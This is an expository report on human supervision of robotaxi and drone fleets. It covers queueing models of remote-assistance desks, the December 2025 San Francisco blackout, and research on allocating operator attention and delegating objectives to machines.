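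Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a Senate hearing at which Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines. Waymo later said in a letter that about half of them do. Senator Markey's office considers the longer delay from abroad a safety risk. This argument is weak for remote assistance, because the extra 100 milliseconds each way add a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 130 metres while an agent thinks for ten seconds. In its report, the office supports its concern with research on remote driving and acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Its objection that Waymo does not require overseas staff to hold a US driver's licence is stronger, because an agent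 who suggests a path needs to know the local road rules.

Tesla's silence matters more because it is the company that lets agents drive. It would be useful for the others to disclose the full time from request to answer, for the slowest requests as well as the average. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is the only figure close to this.

Working conditions can also affect response times. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company published data on how its agents' accuracy or speed changes during a shift.

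### The help desk as a queue

Suppose a company has 1,000 active vehicles. Each sends one request an hour, an answer takes a minute on average, and 20 agents are on duty. Together the agents can answer 1,200 requests an hour:

share of time busy = 1,000 / (20 × 60) = 83%

The spare 17 per cent matters because requests arrive at irregular intervals. If requests arrive at random and answer times also vary randomly, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about six seconds. Two thirds of the requests reach an agent immediately, and the rest wait an average of 18 seconds.

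Pooling the agents makes this possible. If each agent were responsible for a separate group of 50 vehicles, and requests kept arriving at the same rate, the average wait would be five minutes. The agents would be no busier than before, but one would have several cars waiting while another had none and could not help. A busy moment in one neighbourhood usually coincides with a quiet one elsewhere, so pooling evens out the load.

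This works only if the requests are independent of each other. Suppose a power cut makes every vehicle send three requests an hour instead of one. The agents can still answer only 1,200 of the 3,000 requests, so the backlog first grows by 1,800 an hour, or 30 a minute. The growth slows because a stalled car does not reach any more junctions and so stops sending new requests. If every car stops until it gets an answer, the number of stalled cars, S, changes each hour by

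3 × (1,000 − S) − 1,200 = 1,800 − 3S

which reaches zero at S = 600.

| Time since requests tripled | Stalled cars |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 240 |
| 20 minutes | 380 |
| 30 minutes | 470 |
| 1 hour | 570 |
| Eventually | 600 |

At that point, 400 cars are still moving and send 1,200 requests an hour, exactly as many as the agents can answer. The queue has stopped growing, but each stalled car now waits about half an hour. The agents are always busy and answer more requests than on a normal day, so a manager who counted only answers might think the help desk was doing well.

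Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 200 cars stalled, and the company would need 60 agents to get back to 83 per cent. Calling in more staff may take too long, because 240 cars are already stuck after ten minutes. Even if the power returns and requests fall to normal, the original 20 agents would need well over an hour to clear the backlog, unless the cars can resolve their old requests without help.

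A company can instead reduce the number of requests. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. In the example, restoring the normal workload would require withdrawing two thirds of the fleet. Withdrawing cars is easiest before the queue forms, because a car that crosses dark junctions on its way to park may need help at each one.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

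On a Saturday in December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, almost a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that they should cross, a precaution from the early days of the service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

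The cars stopped at junctions and sometimes in the middle of them, with their hazard lights blinking. One passenger, an engineer named Riva, told Fortune (2025) that many people had been crossing the street and that he believed the car did not know what to do. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and decided to get out.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo quickly. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. The blackout overloaded remote assistance, customer support and the emergency hotline at the same time, so no staff would have been free to move from one service to another.

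The mayor called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the roads. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, told the cars to pull over and park, returned them to depots in groups, and resumed service on Sunday afternoon. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

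Accounts of the number of stalled cars differ. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, more than Waymo is thought to have had in the city. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, by the television reporter Wang (2026), cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The larger number probably counts stoppages, including repeat stops by the same car. That is about one long stoppage for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals, although some cars may have stopped for other reasons, such as the traffic ahead.

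#### Competing explanations

Before Waymo explained the backlog, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their agents. Smith listed this as one possibility, along with cars rejecting every suggestion and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then have to free one particular car first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as a separate case.

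Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Missy Cummings, whose 2008 experiment with Mitchell measured how long uncrewed aircraft wait for an operator, considered the blackout foreseeable, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

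The backlog explains more of the evidence, including the long holds on the emergency hotline, than a lost connection does. Networks may also have failed in some places, since Axios reported that the outage had disrupted mobile networks. Koopman's distinction between management and software is not clear-cut either, because managers had too few agents for the surge, but the software's confirmation rule caused it. Either more agents or fewer confirmation requests could have reduced the number of stalled cars.

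Outsiders cannot estimate how much each would have helped, because Waymo has not published the necessary data. At a meeting with state regulators in January, the company admitted to a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised but would not disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it had per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity.

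#### Waymo's changes

Waymo announced software updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. By the March hearing, it had also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a system for deciding which operational problems to handle first.

The software change is the most promising because it reduces the number of requests that reach the queue. If the cars in the earlier example asked for confirmation only a third as often, the 20 agents could cope with the power cut. But a car might then cross on its own where an agent would have told it to wait. Prioritising requests can help an ambulance get past sooner, but the agents still have the same total amount of work.

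Waymo could test both changes by simulating a citywide surge of requests and measuring how long the slowest answers take. Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. Unlike a test of the driving software, a drill would also show whether the hotline works when every department is busy.

### How cooperating vehicles reduce the need for supervisors

Vehicles can also prevent requests by helping each other. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) analyses this idea mathematically for driverless cars merging onto a highway among human drivers. In its model, a shared team of remote supervisors takes control of a car whenever its merge might be dangerous. This is remote driving, unlike the assistance that Waymo's agents provide.

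To decide when a supervisor is necessary, the model calculates the farthest point each vehicle could reach within a few seconds:

distance = starting speed × time + ½ × maximum acceleration × time²

For example, a car at 25 metres per second that can accelerate by 1 metre per second squared could travel 168 metres in six seconds. If both the joining car and a car on the highway could reach the merge point in that time, a supervisor takes over. The rule is deliberately cautious, because most drivers do not accelerate as hard as they can.

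A merging car cannot wait in a queue. If all supervisors are busy, it merges without one. With k supervisors and a workload A, the average number of supervisors that the work would occupy if there were always enough of them, the share of dangerous merges that nobody supervises is

P = (Aᵏ / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᵏ/k!)

The help desk's normal workload of 1,000 one-minute tasks an hour gives A = 16.7. With 20 supervisors, about 8 per cent of cases would go unserved. That share would fall to 0.1 per cent with 30 supervisors and to less than one in a million with 40. This is again the benefit of pooling, and it also depends on requests being independent. If the workload tripled, the same 40 supervisors would miss a quarter of the cases.

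Hickert and colleagues call the remaining share, 1 − P, reliability. It measures whether a supervisor is available, not whether the car avoids a crash. A supervisor can still make a mistake, and many unsupervised merges would end safely.

They then compare three kinds of driverless car on the highway:

- Unconnected cars do not share their plans, so a merging car has to assume that they might accelerate as hard as possible.
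- Connected cars share their planned path. A merging car only needs to know where they will be, which takes up much less of the road than where they might be.
- Cooperative cars also speed up or slow down to make room, and hold back the human drivers behind them.

The last effect can be calculated for a ring-shaped road. Let d be the fraction of the ring that a human driver could cover within the time limit, and S the number of cooperative cars, all placed at random. The chance that a particular human driver makes a supervisor necessary falls from d to

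(1 − (1 − d)^(S+1)) / (S + 1)

because any human driver behind the nearest cooperative car can no longer reach the merge point first. With d = 0.1 and five cooperative cars, the chance falls from 10 to 7.8 per cent. If human drivers tend to bunch up behind the cooperative cars, it falls further, to 5.2 per cent in one version of the model.

As the share of driverless cars, p, rises, more merges might need supervision, but the merging cars have fewer human drivers to meet, since the human share is 1 − p. Without the blocking effect, the workload is roughly proportional to p × (1 − p), which is highest when half the cars are driverless. This helps explain why Hickert and colleagues find that a fairly even mixture is the hardest to supervise. Blocking reduces the workload further as p rises, so each supervisor can look after more cars when more of the traffic is driverless.

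In an example from Hickert and colleagues with 30 per cent driverless cars, a team of supervisors covers 99.9999 per cent of dangerous merges if the cars cooperate and just over 90 per cent if they do not. The size of this improvement depends on many idealised assumptions, including a single lane, free-flowing traffic and cars that are equally likely to be anywhere on the ring. The researchers did not test the system on a road or in a traffic simulator.

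Handing over control may be a bigger problem. In the model, a supervisor has five to eight seconds to take over a car remotely at highway speed. But Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour, and the other companies do not offer it in normal service, so the exact staffing numbers are of little use to a robotaxi company today.

The paper's simpler estimate also needs caution. If a supervisor spends 60 seconds on the merge in each 18-minute highway trip, one person could in theory supervise 18 cars without any cooperation. Since only a third of US driving is on such roads, the researchers raise the figure to 52 cars in one calculation but give 66 elsewhere in the same passage. Like the basic fan-out formula, both figures assume that no car has to wait for attention.

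The more useful idea for robotaxis is for cars to solve some problems together before anyone has to answer a request. In a blackout, the first car to cross a junction could report that the traffic light is out and how traffic is behaving, so the cars behind it might not need to ask for help. But if the first report is wrong, every car that relies on it could make the same mistake. The cars would also need a communication network, which the blackout may disrupt.

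### The same queue in the air

In drone delivery, where one person can oversee many aircraft, requests for help have a stricter deadline than they do for robotaxis. A robotaxi can wait half an hour for an answer, although it may block a street, but a drone with ten minutes of spare battery has to land or fly home long before then. Each drone therefore needs a safe fallback that works without an answer, and the fleet needs enough landing sites for many drones to use that fallback at once.

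Hickert and colleagues say errors on the road are arguably more dangerous than errors with typical uncrewed aircraft, because human drivers are nearby. That may justify assigning each supervisor more aircraft than cars on an ordinary day. But a sudden storm can affect every drone in an area, just as the blackout affected every robotaxi. Twenty drones that all need a landing site at once may also get in each other's way.

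## Deciding which machine gets human attention

If twenty drones need a landing site at once, a person or a program has to decide which one an operator helps first. This is the allocation problem. A fleet has far more machines than operators, and each operator can help only one machine at a time and loses time with every switch. Estimates of which machine needs help most are also uncertain.

### Two drones and two rules

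Suppose one operator supervises drones three and eight. Each request takes the operator 10 seconds to understand and 30 seconds to resolve. Drone three sends a request at second 0, and drone eight sends one with a higher urgency score at second 25. Under "first come, first served", the operator finishes with drone three before turning to drone eight. Under "most urgent first", the operator switches to drone eight immediately and later needs another 10 seconds to understand drone three's situation again.

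| Rule | Drone three is ready at | Drone eight is ready at |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Most urgent first | 90 seconds | 65 seconds |

Only "most urgent first" saves drone eight if its battery is failing and it will crash at second 70. But if the score is wrong and drone eight is just hovering in front of smoke, it gains 15 seconds while drone three loses 50.

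Switching therefore loses a net 35 seconds of searching. If a crash would lose an hour of searching, switching is worthwhile even if the warning has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. If a crash would lose only a minute, the chance has to be above 58 per cent.

Urgency is also a poor guide when help would come too late. A drone that will crash in 20 seconds is the most urgent case in the fleet, but an operator who needs 40 seconds cannot save it. A better rule is to compare what will happen with and without help.

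### Fleet-DAgger

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied fleets that learn from the help they receive. All the robots use the same policy, the software that chooses an action in each situation, so correcting one robot can improve them all. DAgger is short for "dataset aggregation", a method that adds people's corrections to the robot's training examples while it works. The researchers' own version of Fleet-DAgger repeats these steps:

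1. The software checks whether each robot has violated a constraint, for example by falling over, and cannot continue without a person.
2. It measures uncertainty. Several neural networks, trained on different parts of the data, each propose an action. The more the proposals differ, the higher the uncertainty.
3. It estimates risk, the probability that the robot will violate a constraint. A separate network learns to do this from recorded failures.
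4. A priority function ranks robots that have violated a constraint first, then uncertain robots, then robots at risk. Uncertainty and risk below fixed thresholds count as zero.
5. People who have just started helping a robot stay with it for a minimum time. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot that nobody is helping. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
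6. The person resets a failed robot or steers a working one. The system adds the steering commands to the shared data and retrains the policy for the whole fleet.

At the start of training, the software leaves failed robots where they are, because an untrained robot would soon fall again. People instead spend their time steering a few others and producing useful examples.

Hoque and colleagues measure success by return on human effort:

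return on human effort = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

R is the total reward, which in the experiments is the number of completed tasks, and H is the total time people spend helping. With 10 people, 100 robots, 2,000 completed tasks and 400 units of human time, the result is (10/100) × 2,000 / (1 + 400), or about 0.5. But the same fleet would also score 0.5 if it completed only five tasks without any help. In the experiments, one variant scored highly early on because it requested very little help, although it completed few tasks. The measure should therefore always appear beside the number of completed tasks. The measure also counts a robot's fall only through lost tasks and reset time, which is not enough if the fall could injure someone.

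#### Simulated and physical results

The simulations had 100 robots and ten supervisors, with fully trained control programs in place of human supervisors. The robots were two-legged walkers, four-legged walkers or hands that manipulated a cube. In all three cases, the robots completed more tasks with the new ranking than with the alternatives, and the return on human effort was higher, up to 8.8 times as high.

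Hoque and colleagues then tested the trained policies without further steering. The table shows how many tasks each fleet completed.

| How the system had allocated help | Two-legged robots | Four-legged robots | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Most uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| Failed, then uncertain, then at-risk robots | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| For comparison: the supervisor program in full control | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

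Random help took about as much supervision as the new ranking but produced the best policy for the hands. This may be because random help covered a wider range of situations, while the ranking kept returning to similar ones. The figures are averages of only three runs, and no method came close to the supervisor program on this task.

In the physical experiment, four robot arms pushed cubes towards a goal while two of the researchers helped over the internet. The new ranking did only slightly better on every measure. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is less informative with human helpers. A person may choose any of several equally good pushes, so the networks can disagree even when none of the pushes they propose would be a mistake.

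The model also assumes that people always know what every robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly. In the two-drone example, this assumption would remove the ten seconds the operator needs to understand each situation. Real operators would therefore gain less from frequent switching than the simulations suggest.

### An index for the value of helping now

In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) consider robots that do not learn. Each robot works through a series of tasks and is in either a normal or a fault state. In each time step it may finish its task, switch states or stay as it is, with probabilities that depend on whether an operator is helping. A robot in a fault state stays there until an operator helps it.

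A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states: normal or faulty on each task, plus finished. Twelve such robots have 15¹², or about 130 trillion, combinations of states, far too many to work out the best decision for each. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a "restless bandit". The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler chooses which levers to pull. "Restless" means that the machines nobody chooses also change, just as robots continue their tasks and get stuck while the operator is busy elsewhere.

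The solution is to imagine that operators charge a fee for each minute of help. Help is worth buying below a certain fee, called the Whittle index, but not above it. The software calculates this index separately for each robot and sends the M operators to the M robots with the highest positive values. Adding a robot to the fleet does not change the other robots' values.

For a stuck drone with one task left, the index works out as

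index = constant × cost of a minute stuck × chance that a minute of help frees it

Suppose drone three loses 4 points a minute and the operator has a 30 per cent chance of freeing it in any minute. Drone eight loses only 2 points a minute, but the operator's chance of freeing it is 90 per cent. Without the constant they share, drone three's index is 1.2 and drone eight's is 1.8. The operator should help drone eight first, even though drone three is losing points faster. The expected total loss is then about 20 points, compared with 22 in the opposite order.

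Ranking by index requires a property called indexability, which means that if help is not worth buying in a given situation at one fee, it is not worth buying there at any higher fee. If help were worth buying at a fee of 5, not at 6, but again at 7, a single number could not describe its value.

Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions that guarantee this property, and software can check them for each robot separately. The conditions always hold if a fault doesn't make it harder for the operator to drive the robot to its next waypoint, for example when the robot has stopped because it cannot determine how to pass an obstacle. If the operator has to repair the fault first, faults must not be too common and repairs must succeed often enough. The paper's example puts the operator's minimum chance of success at 14.62 per cent per time step, but the paper's formula gives about 20 per cent for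 the same values.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, where the best possible policy could be calculated, the index policy performed within 13 per cent of the optimum. With up to 25 robots, it did better than the other fast methods. The worst was a reactive rule that sent operators only to robots that were already stuck. Helping a robot that still works but is likely to get stuck soon can therefore be worthwhile. These results depend on knowing every robot's probabilities in advance, and the experiments involved no human operators.

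### Learning from the operator's choices

Those probabilities are hard to obtain for a new fleet. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, instead let a person manage four robots, record which one the person chooses to control at each moment, and train a model to make the same choice among twelve. The model gives each robot a score φ and assumes that the person chooses robot i with probability

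P(i) = e^φ(i) / (e^φ(1) + e^φ(2) + … + e^φ(n))

Four drones with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 would have probabilities of being chosen of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The formula compares robots with each other, which matters because an operator may ignore a drone in trouble when another is in worse trouble. A simpler model that treated every ignored robot as needing no help agreed with a simulated operator's first choice only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the comparative model.

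Twelve people then managed twelve robots in a video game. They did significantly better when the model regularly switched them to a robot it had selected than when they chose robots themselves. In an earlier pilot, the software only highlighted a suggested robot, and participants tended to find the suggestions confusing and preferred automatic switching.

### When people prefer to choose for themselves

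Crandall, Cummings and colleagues found the opposite preference in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (2011). Participants had eight minutes to collect objects from a building using simulated robots, and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. In a first study, participants scored best with four to six robots. With eight, they could have left two outside, but most sent in too many and had to rush them out in the last minute.

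The researchers calculated which robots the operator should help first in each minute of the mission. Their model predicted that following this order with eight robots would raise the score by almost three points. Twelve new participants tried three versions of the interface:

- In the manual version, they chose the robots themselves.
- In the guided version, the software highlighted its recommendations.
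- In the automatic version, they pressed "Next" and the software chose a robot.

The scores did not differ significantly. People spent 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction with the automatic version than with the manual one, apparently because they first had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. They reported lower workload with the automatic version, but eight of the twelve liked it least, and eight preferred the guided one.

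A minor change to the equipment also made the model's predictions less accurate. A more sensitive mouse wheel cut the average visual search task from 20 to 15 seconds, which changed how much the team could achieve. Crandall and colleagues concluded that such models should guide operators' attention but not dictate it.

Swamy and colleagues' participants mostly had to steer whichever robot was in difficulty, while Crandall and colleagues' participants also had to decide how many robots to send in and when to bring them out. Automatic switching may have interrupted those plans. This explanation is plausible but not established, because each study had only twelve participants.

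#### Good and bad advice

*Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues, 2017) reports better results with advice that operators were free to ignore. Participants packed up to 26 orders in a simulated warehouse with ten robots, while software recommended one action at a time. Computer science students packed an average of 24 orders with the advice and 22 without it. Planning the advice two actions ahead raised the average from 23.8 to 25. Among students from other subjects, planning three actions ahead instead of two raised the average from 18.4 to 21.2.

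The computer science students followed 92 per cent of the one-step recommendations but only 81 per cent of the better two-step ones, perhaps because the benefit of the latter was harder to see. The other students followed more than 98 per cent of either kind they received, and operators who accept nearly everything are unlikely to catch bad advice.

In an earlier trial, software recommended tasks in the order in which they came up. Participants packed fewer than eight orders on average, compared with more than 20 among computer science students without the software. But the researchers paid participants for each recommendation they followed, while the students received money only for orders and had already practised the task. The trial therefore shows how much harm bad advice might do when people have a reason to follow it, not how they would normally respond. In Crandall and colleagues'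 guided version, where nobody paid participants to follow the recommendations, their choices matched them only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when they saw none.

### Failures that trigger no request

Suppose ash has covered the lens of drone five. Its battery, position and motors are normal, and its pictures show no warm patches, so it sends no request for attention. The drone will miss any survivor in its strip, even though the status board shows steady progress.

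None of the allocation methods reliably solves this problem. In Fleet-DAgger, networks trained on similar examples can all output the same wrong action, so the uncertainty score is low and the robot may get no help even if someone is free. Dahiya and colleagues assume that the software can detect every fault. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their model can at best match the operator's judgement. If operators overlook dirty lenses when they manage four drones, the model will probably miss them when there are twelve.

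*Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control* argues that robots able to recognise their own abnormal status can spare operators "unneeded routine checks". This saves work when the robots do recognise their faults. But if drone five doesn't recognise the ash as a problem, a routine look at its camera would reveal it.

#### Calibration

Calibrated risk estimates can help: about 10 per cent of drones with an estimated risk of 10 per cent do fail. The operator's company can check calibration by grouping similar past estimates and counting the failures in each group. Calibration matters for setting thresholds. In Hoque and colleagues' simulations, any risk below 0.5 counted as zero, so an estimated 45 per cent chance of failure did not raise a robot's priority for help.

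Calibrated estimates can still fail to identify the faulty machine. If one drone in twelve has a dirty lens and the software gives every drone a risk of one in twelve, the estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help an operator choose which drone to check. The estimates can also become miscalibrated when the smoke is thicker than on any earlier flight. And if the records include only failures that somebody noticed, the software will look better calibrated than it is.

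#### Random checks and what they cost

Another remedy is for the operator to check machines that have not sent a request. Suppose the operator spends ten seconds every minute checking one of the twelve drones, chosen at random, and always recognises a dirty lens. The operator reaches drone five after twelve minutes on average, but there is a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than half an hour. If the operator checks the drones in a fixed order instead, reaching drone five takes six minutes on average and never more than twelve.

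Checking machines in a fixed order is usually better for finding a lasting fault, but random checks are safer if the fault comes and goes in a regular pattern. For example, low sun might blind a drone's camera each time the drone turns west, and a fixed schedule could keep missing those moments.

Either way, the checks take up a sixth of the operator's time. In the earlier fan-out example, this would reduce the number of drones one person can manage from nine to seven. Checking every two minutes halves the time spent on checks but doubles the average delay before the operator finds the ash.

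Random checks also show how often the software misses a fault. If 200 checks reveal four faults that no drone reported, about 2 per cent of the drones have an unnoticed fault at any time. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, but even this rough estimate helps operators decide how much checking is worthwhile.

Random help led to the best policy in Hoque and colleagues' work with the robotic hands, which gives some indirect support for spreading attention more widely. But this is weak evidence for random checks, because the helpers were correcting robots rather than looking for hidden faults, and random help did worse with both kinds of walking robot.

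### Fleets that learn with less human help

Newer work addresses how much help a fleet needs and how operators provide it. *HECTOR* (2026) proposes a system in which the operator and the fleet can send requests to each other. It notes that interfaces for large, mixed fleets in changing and partly unknown surroundings remain largely unexplored. Its tests with people used simulated robots.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots without additional examples of correct actions from experts. It also describes two systems, SOP and LWD, that learn from human interventions and the robots' own attempts. Another method it describes, by Ghasemipour and colleagues, predicts how many steps remain in a task and uses the predictions to detect success, so that a fleet can practise with little supervision.

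Less supervision leaves people free for other work, but it makes unnoticed failures more serious. If the software wrongly counts a dropped object as a success, the shared policy can learn to repeat that failure on every robot. Supervisors therefore need to check some reported successes too.

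## Giving machines an objective instead of commands

In objective delegation, the last of the four roles, the software fills in whatever the operator leaves out, so an incomplete order can also lead machines to the wrong result.

### What a complete delegation contains

Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, models the control of uncrewed vehicles on the way managers instruct staff. He distinguishes five kinds of instruction: a goal to achieve, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things that any plan must include, and priorities for comparing outcomes. The choice between a goal and a plan matters most when conditions change. A machine given a goal must reach it by any available means, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. In either case, the machine must report if it can't do so. If smoke covers the northern end of the valley, drones ordered to fly strips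 from north to south will film the smoke, while drones ordered to film every stream before dark can start in the south.

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) studies fighter pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. It describes a task by its place, action, time, constraints and tactics. Miller adds that every delegation also hands over some authority to decide. Together, these ideas suggest that a complete order has six parts.

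| Part | Example from the forest | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired result | Find the two missing hikers | The drones complete their flights, whether or not the flights help |
| Priorities | Streams before ridges if time runs short | Software chooses what to drop |
| Limits | Keep away from the helicopter landing site | The fastest route crosses the helicopter's path |
| Resources | Ten drones until dark, two in reserve | The planner uses all twelve |
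| Authority to replan | Drones may swap strips but may not skip a stream | Every change waits for the operator, or the software may change anything |
| Conditions for reporting back | A possible sighting, a lost drone, or a delay of more than ten minutes | The operator learns of a failure at the end |

How much work the operator saves depends largely on how much the software is allowed to replan. If the operator must approve each swap between drones, they again have to answer requests from a whole fleet. But software that is allowed to change anything can meet the deadline by leaving out the streams.

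Reporting conditions involve a similar choice. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) gives the example of an anaesthetist who supervises several colleagues. The anaesthetist wants to review each plan at the start and hear about progress occasionally, but to be interrupted only for a significant deviation. An explicit order makes this possible, because nobody can detect a deviation without knowing what the supervisor expected.

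### Commander's intent and unstated background

Armed forces have long delegated objectives through commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome. It lets subordinates change the plan when circumstances change. An officer ordered to hold a bridge so that a column can cross by dawn will look for a ford if the bridge collapses. Software instructed only to hold the bridge may keep guarding it after the collapse, because the instruction doesn't include the purpose.

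Stating the purpose removes only part of this difference, because the officer also has training, knowledge of the law and common sense. Miller calls such shared background a "backplane". A football captain who calls for a long pass does not need to forbid the team from shooting the opposing players, even though that would make the pass easier to complete. A machine has only the background that its designers gave it or that it learned from its training data.

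Many uncrewed aircraft already fly to a designated point if they lose the control signal, and warn the operator when they have just enough fuel left to return. Miller argues that software should also apply such rules before a mission, by warning the operator if a plan will bring the fuel down to that level. Similarly, a machine should ask for confirmation of an order it will probably not survive.

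Language models are trained on large amounts of text, so they can supply more background knowledge than the software Miller had in mind. A model may well produce a plan that keeps drones away from a rescue helicopter without being instructed to. But the operator cannot know in advance which unstated rules the model will apply, or whether it will apply them every time. Limits that protect people therefore still belong in the order or in fixed software.

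### Plays

One way to give an order quickly is to agree on most of it beforehand. A play is a named plan with adjustable parts, like a set move in a team sport. Miller developed this idea with Raja Parasuraman and others in a system called Playbook. Playbook stores each play as a hierarchy, breaking tasks into smaller tasks until each one is an action the machine can carry out by itself.

Miller's main example is an "airfield denial" mission for a group of uncrewed combat aircraft. The software has a template for the mission with an approach, an attack and a return, and possibly an attack on air defences. The operator must supply a target, a home base, an assembly point and a meeting point. The operator can then leave the rest to the planner or specify more, such as which aircraft take part, whether they approach in formation, and what route they follow. The planner checks the plan and reports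 if it is impossible, for example because the target is too far away for the available fuel. In the simplest case, five selections produce a complete plan for several aircraft.

A "valley sweep" play could do the same for the forest search. The operator would choose a valley, a deadline and a landing site, and the software would already have the spacing, height and order of the strips. The short name can also hide a misunderstanding. If the stored play includes only one pass over the streams, an operator who believes that "sweep" includes a second won't ask for it.

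In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against a team of equal size. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, set waypoints by hand, or do both.

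In the first experiment, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when participants could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, participants did better when they could use both plays and waypoints than when they had only one, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces led to better results with four robots, but not with eight.

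A likely reason is that choosing the right kind of command takes attention, and an operator with eight robots has half as much time for each as an operator with four. The experiments do not establish this. If it is correct, an interface for many machines needs default plays that work without adjustment, while still letting the operator change the details in the few cases that need it.

### Choosing how much to delegate

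Heilemann and colleagues let the operator choose how much to delegate separately for each task. After selecting a task, such as photographing a building, the pilot could hand it to the planning software at four levels:

- The team: the software chooses the aircraft and when it does the task.
- A particular aircraft: the software chooses where the task fits among that aircraft's other tasks.
- A position in an aircraft's task list: the software adjusts the times.
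- A fixed start time: the software has to arrange everything else around it.

In the forest, an operator with no preference among the drones could assign "film the ravine" to the whole team. An operator who knows that drone seven has the best thermal camera could assign the task to that drone and leave the timing open.

Eight German Air Force pilots tried the system in a fighter simulator. They flew two missions with the planning software and two in which they assigned every task by hand. Delegating a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the software. This average excludes delegations longer than 20 seconds. Most of those were done by hand and often took that long because one task depended on another, so the average probably understates the software's advantage. When a new task delayed others, the software adjusted them automatically.

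The pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two when planning with the software. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds by hand and about 20 with the software, which pointed out conflicts. These times are encouraging but weak evidence, because they come from only five errors.

The pilots did not always delegate as much as they could. For single-aircraft tasks, they mostly chose the exact position in an aircraft's task list, though some preferred to choose only the aircraft. But they handled 81 per cent of complex situations with a "team task", which the software split into parts and distributed. This took about 9.5 seconds less than assigning each part manually. They later moved 9 of the 105 parts, and the software had given all 9 to the pilot's own aircraft. Some pilots did not want those jobs, even though the plans were technically valid.

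The pilots never reassigned a part that the software had given to an uncrewed aircraft. They may have had no reason to, or they may not have looked closely. In a second set of missions with the same system, they trusted the aircraft and did little monitoring. Heilemann and colleagues say future tests should include failures by the planner and the aircraft. Without such failures, the pilots' high trust is weak evidence of whether they would catch a bad plan.

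The system also treats a swarm as a single team member. The pilot gives the swarm a task, and software called a swarm avatar converts it into settings for the swarm's local rules, so the pilot never commands individual members. Pilots needed about as much effort to delegate and monitor missions with a swarm as without one. However, Heilemann and colleagues found that delegation may take too long in time-critical situations, even when the interface works well.

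### Adjustable objective functions

Plays and tasks still name activities, whereas an objective function scores every possible plan so that the software can search for the highest-scoring one. The coverage map that steers a swarm works this way. Designers usually fix the formula in advance, which causes trouble when the operator's priorities change during a mission.

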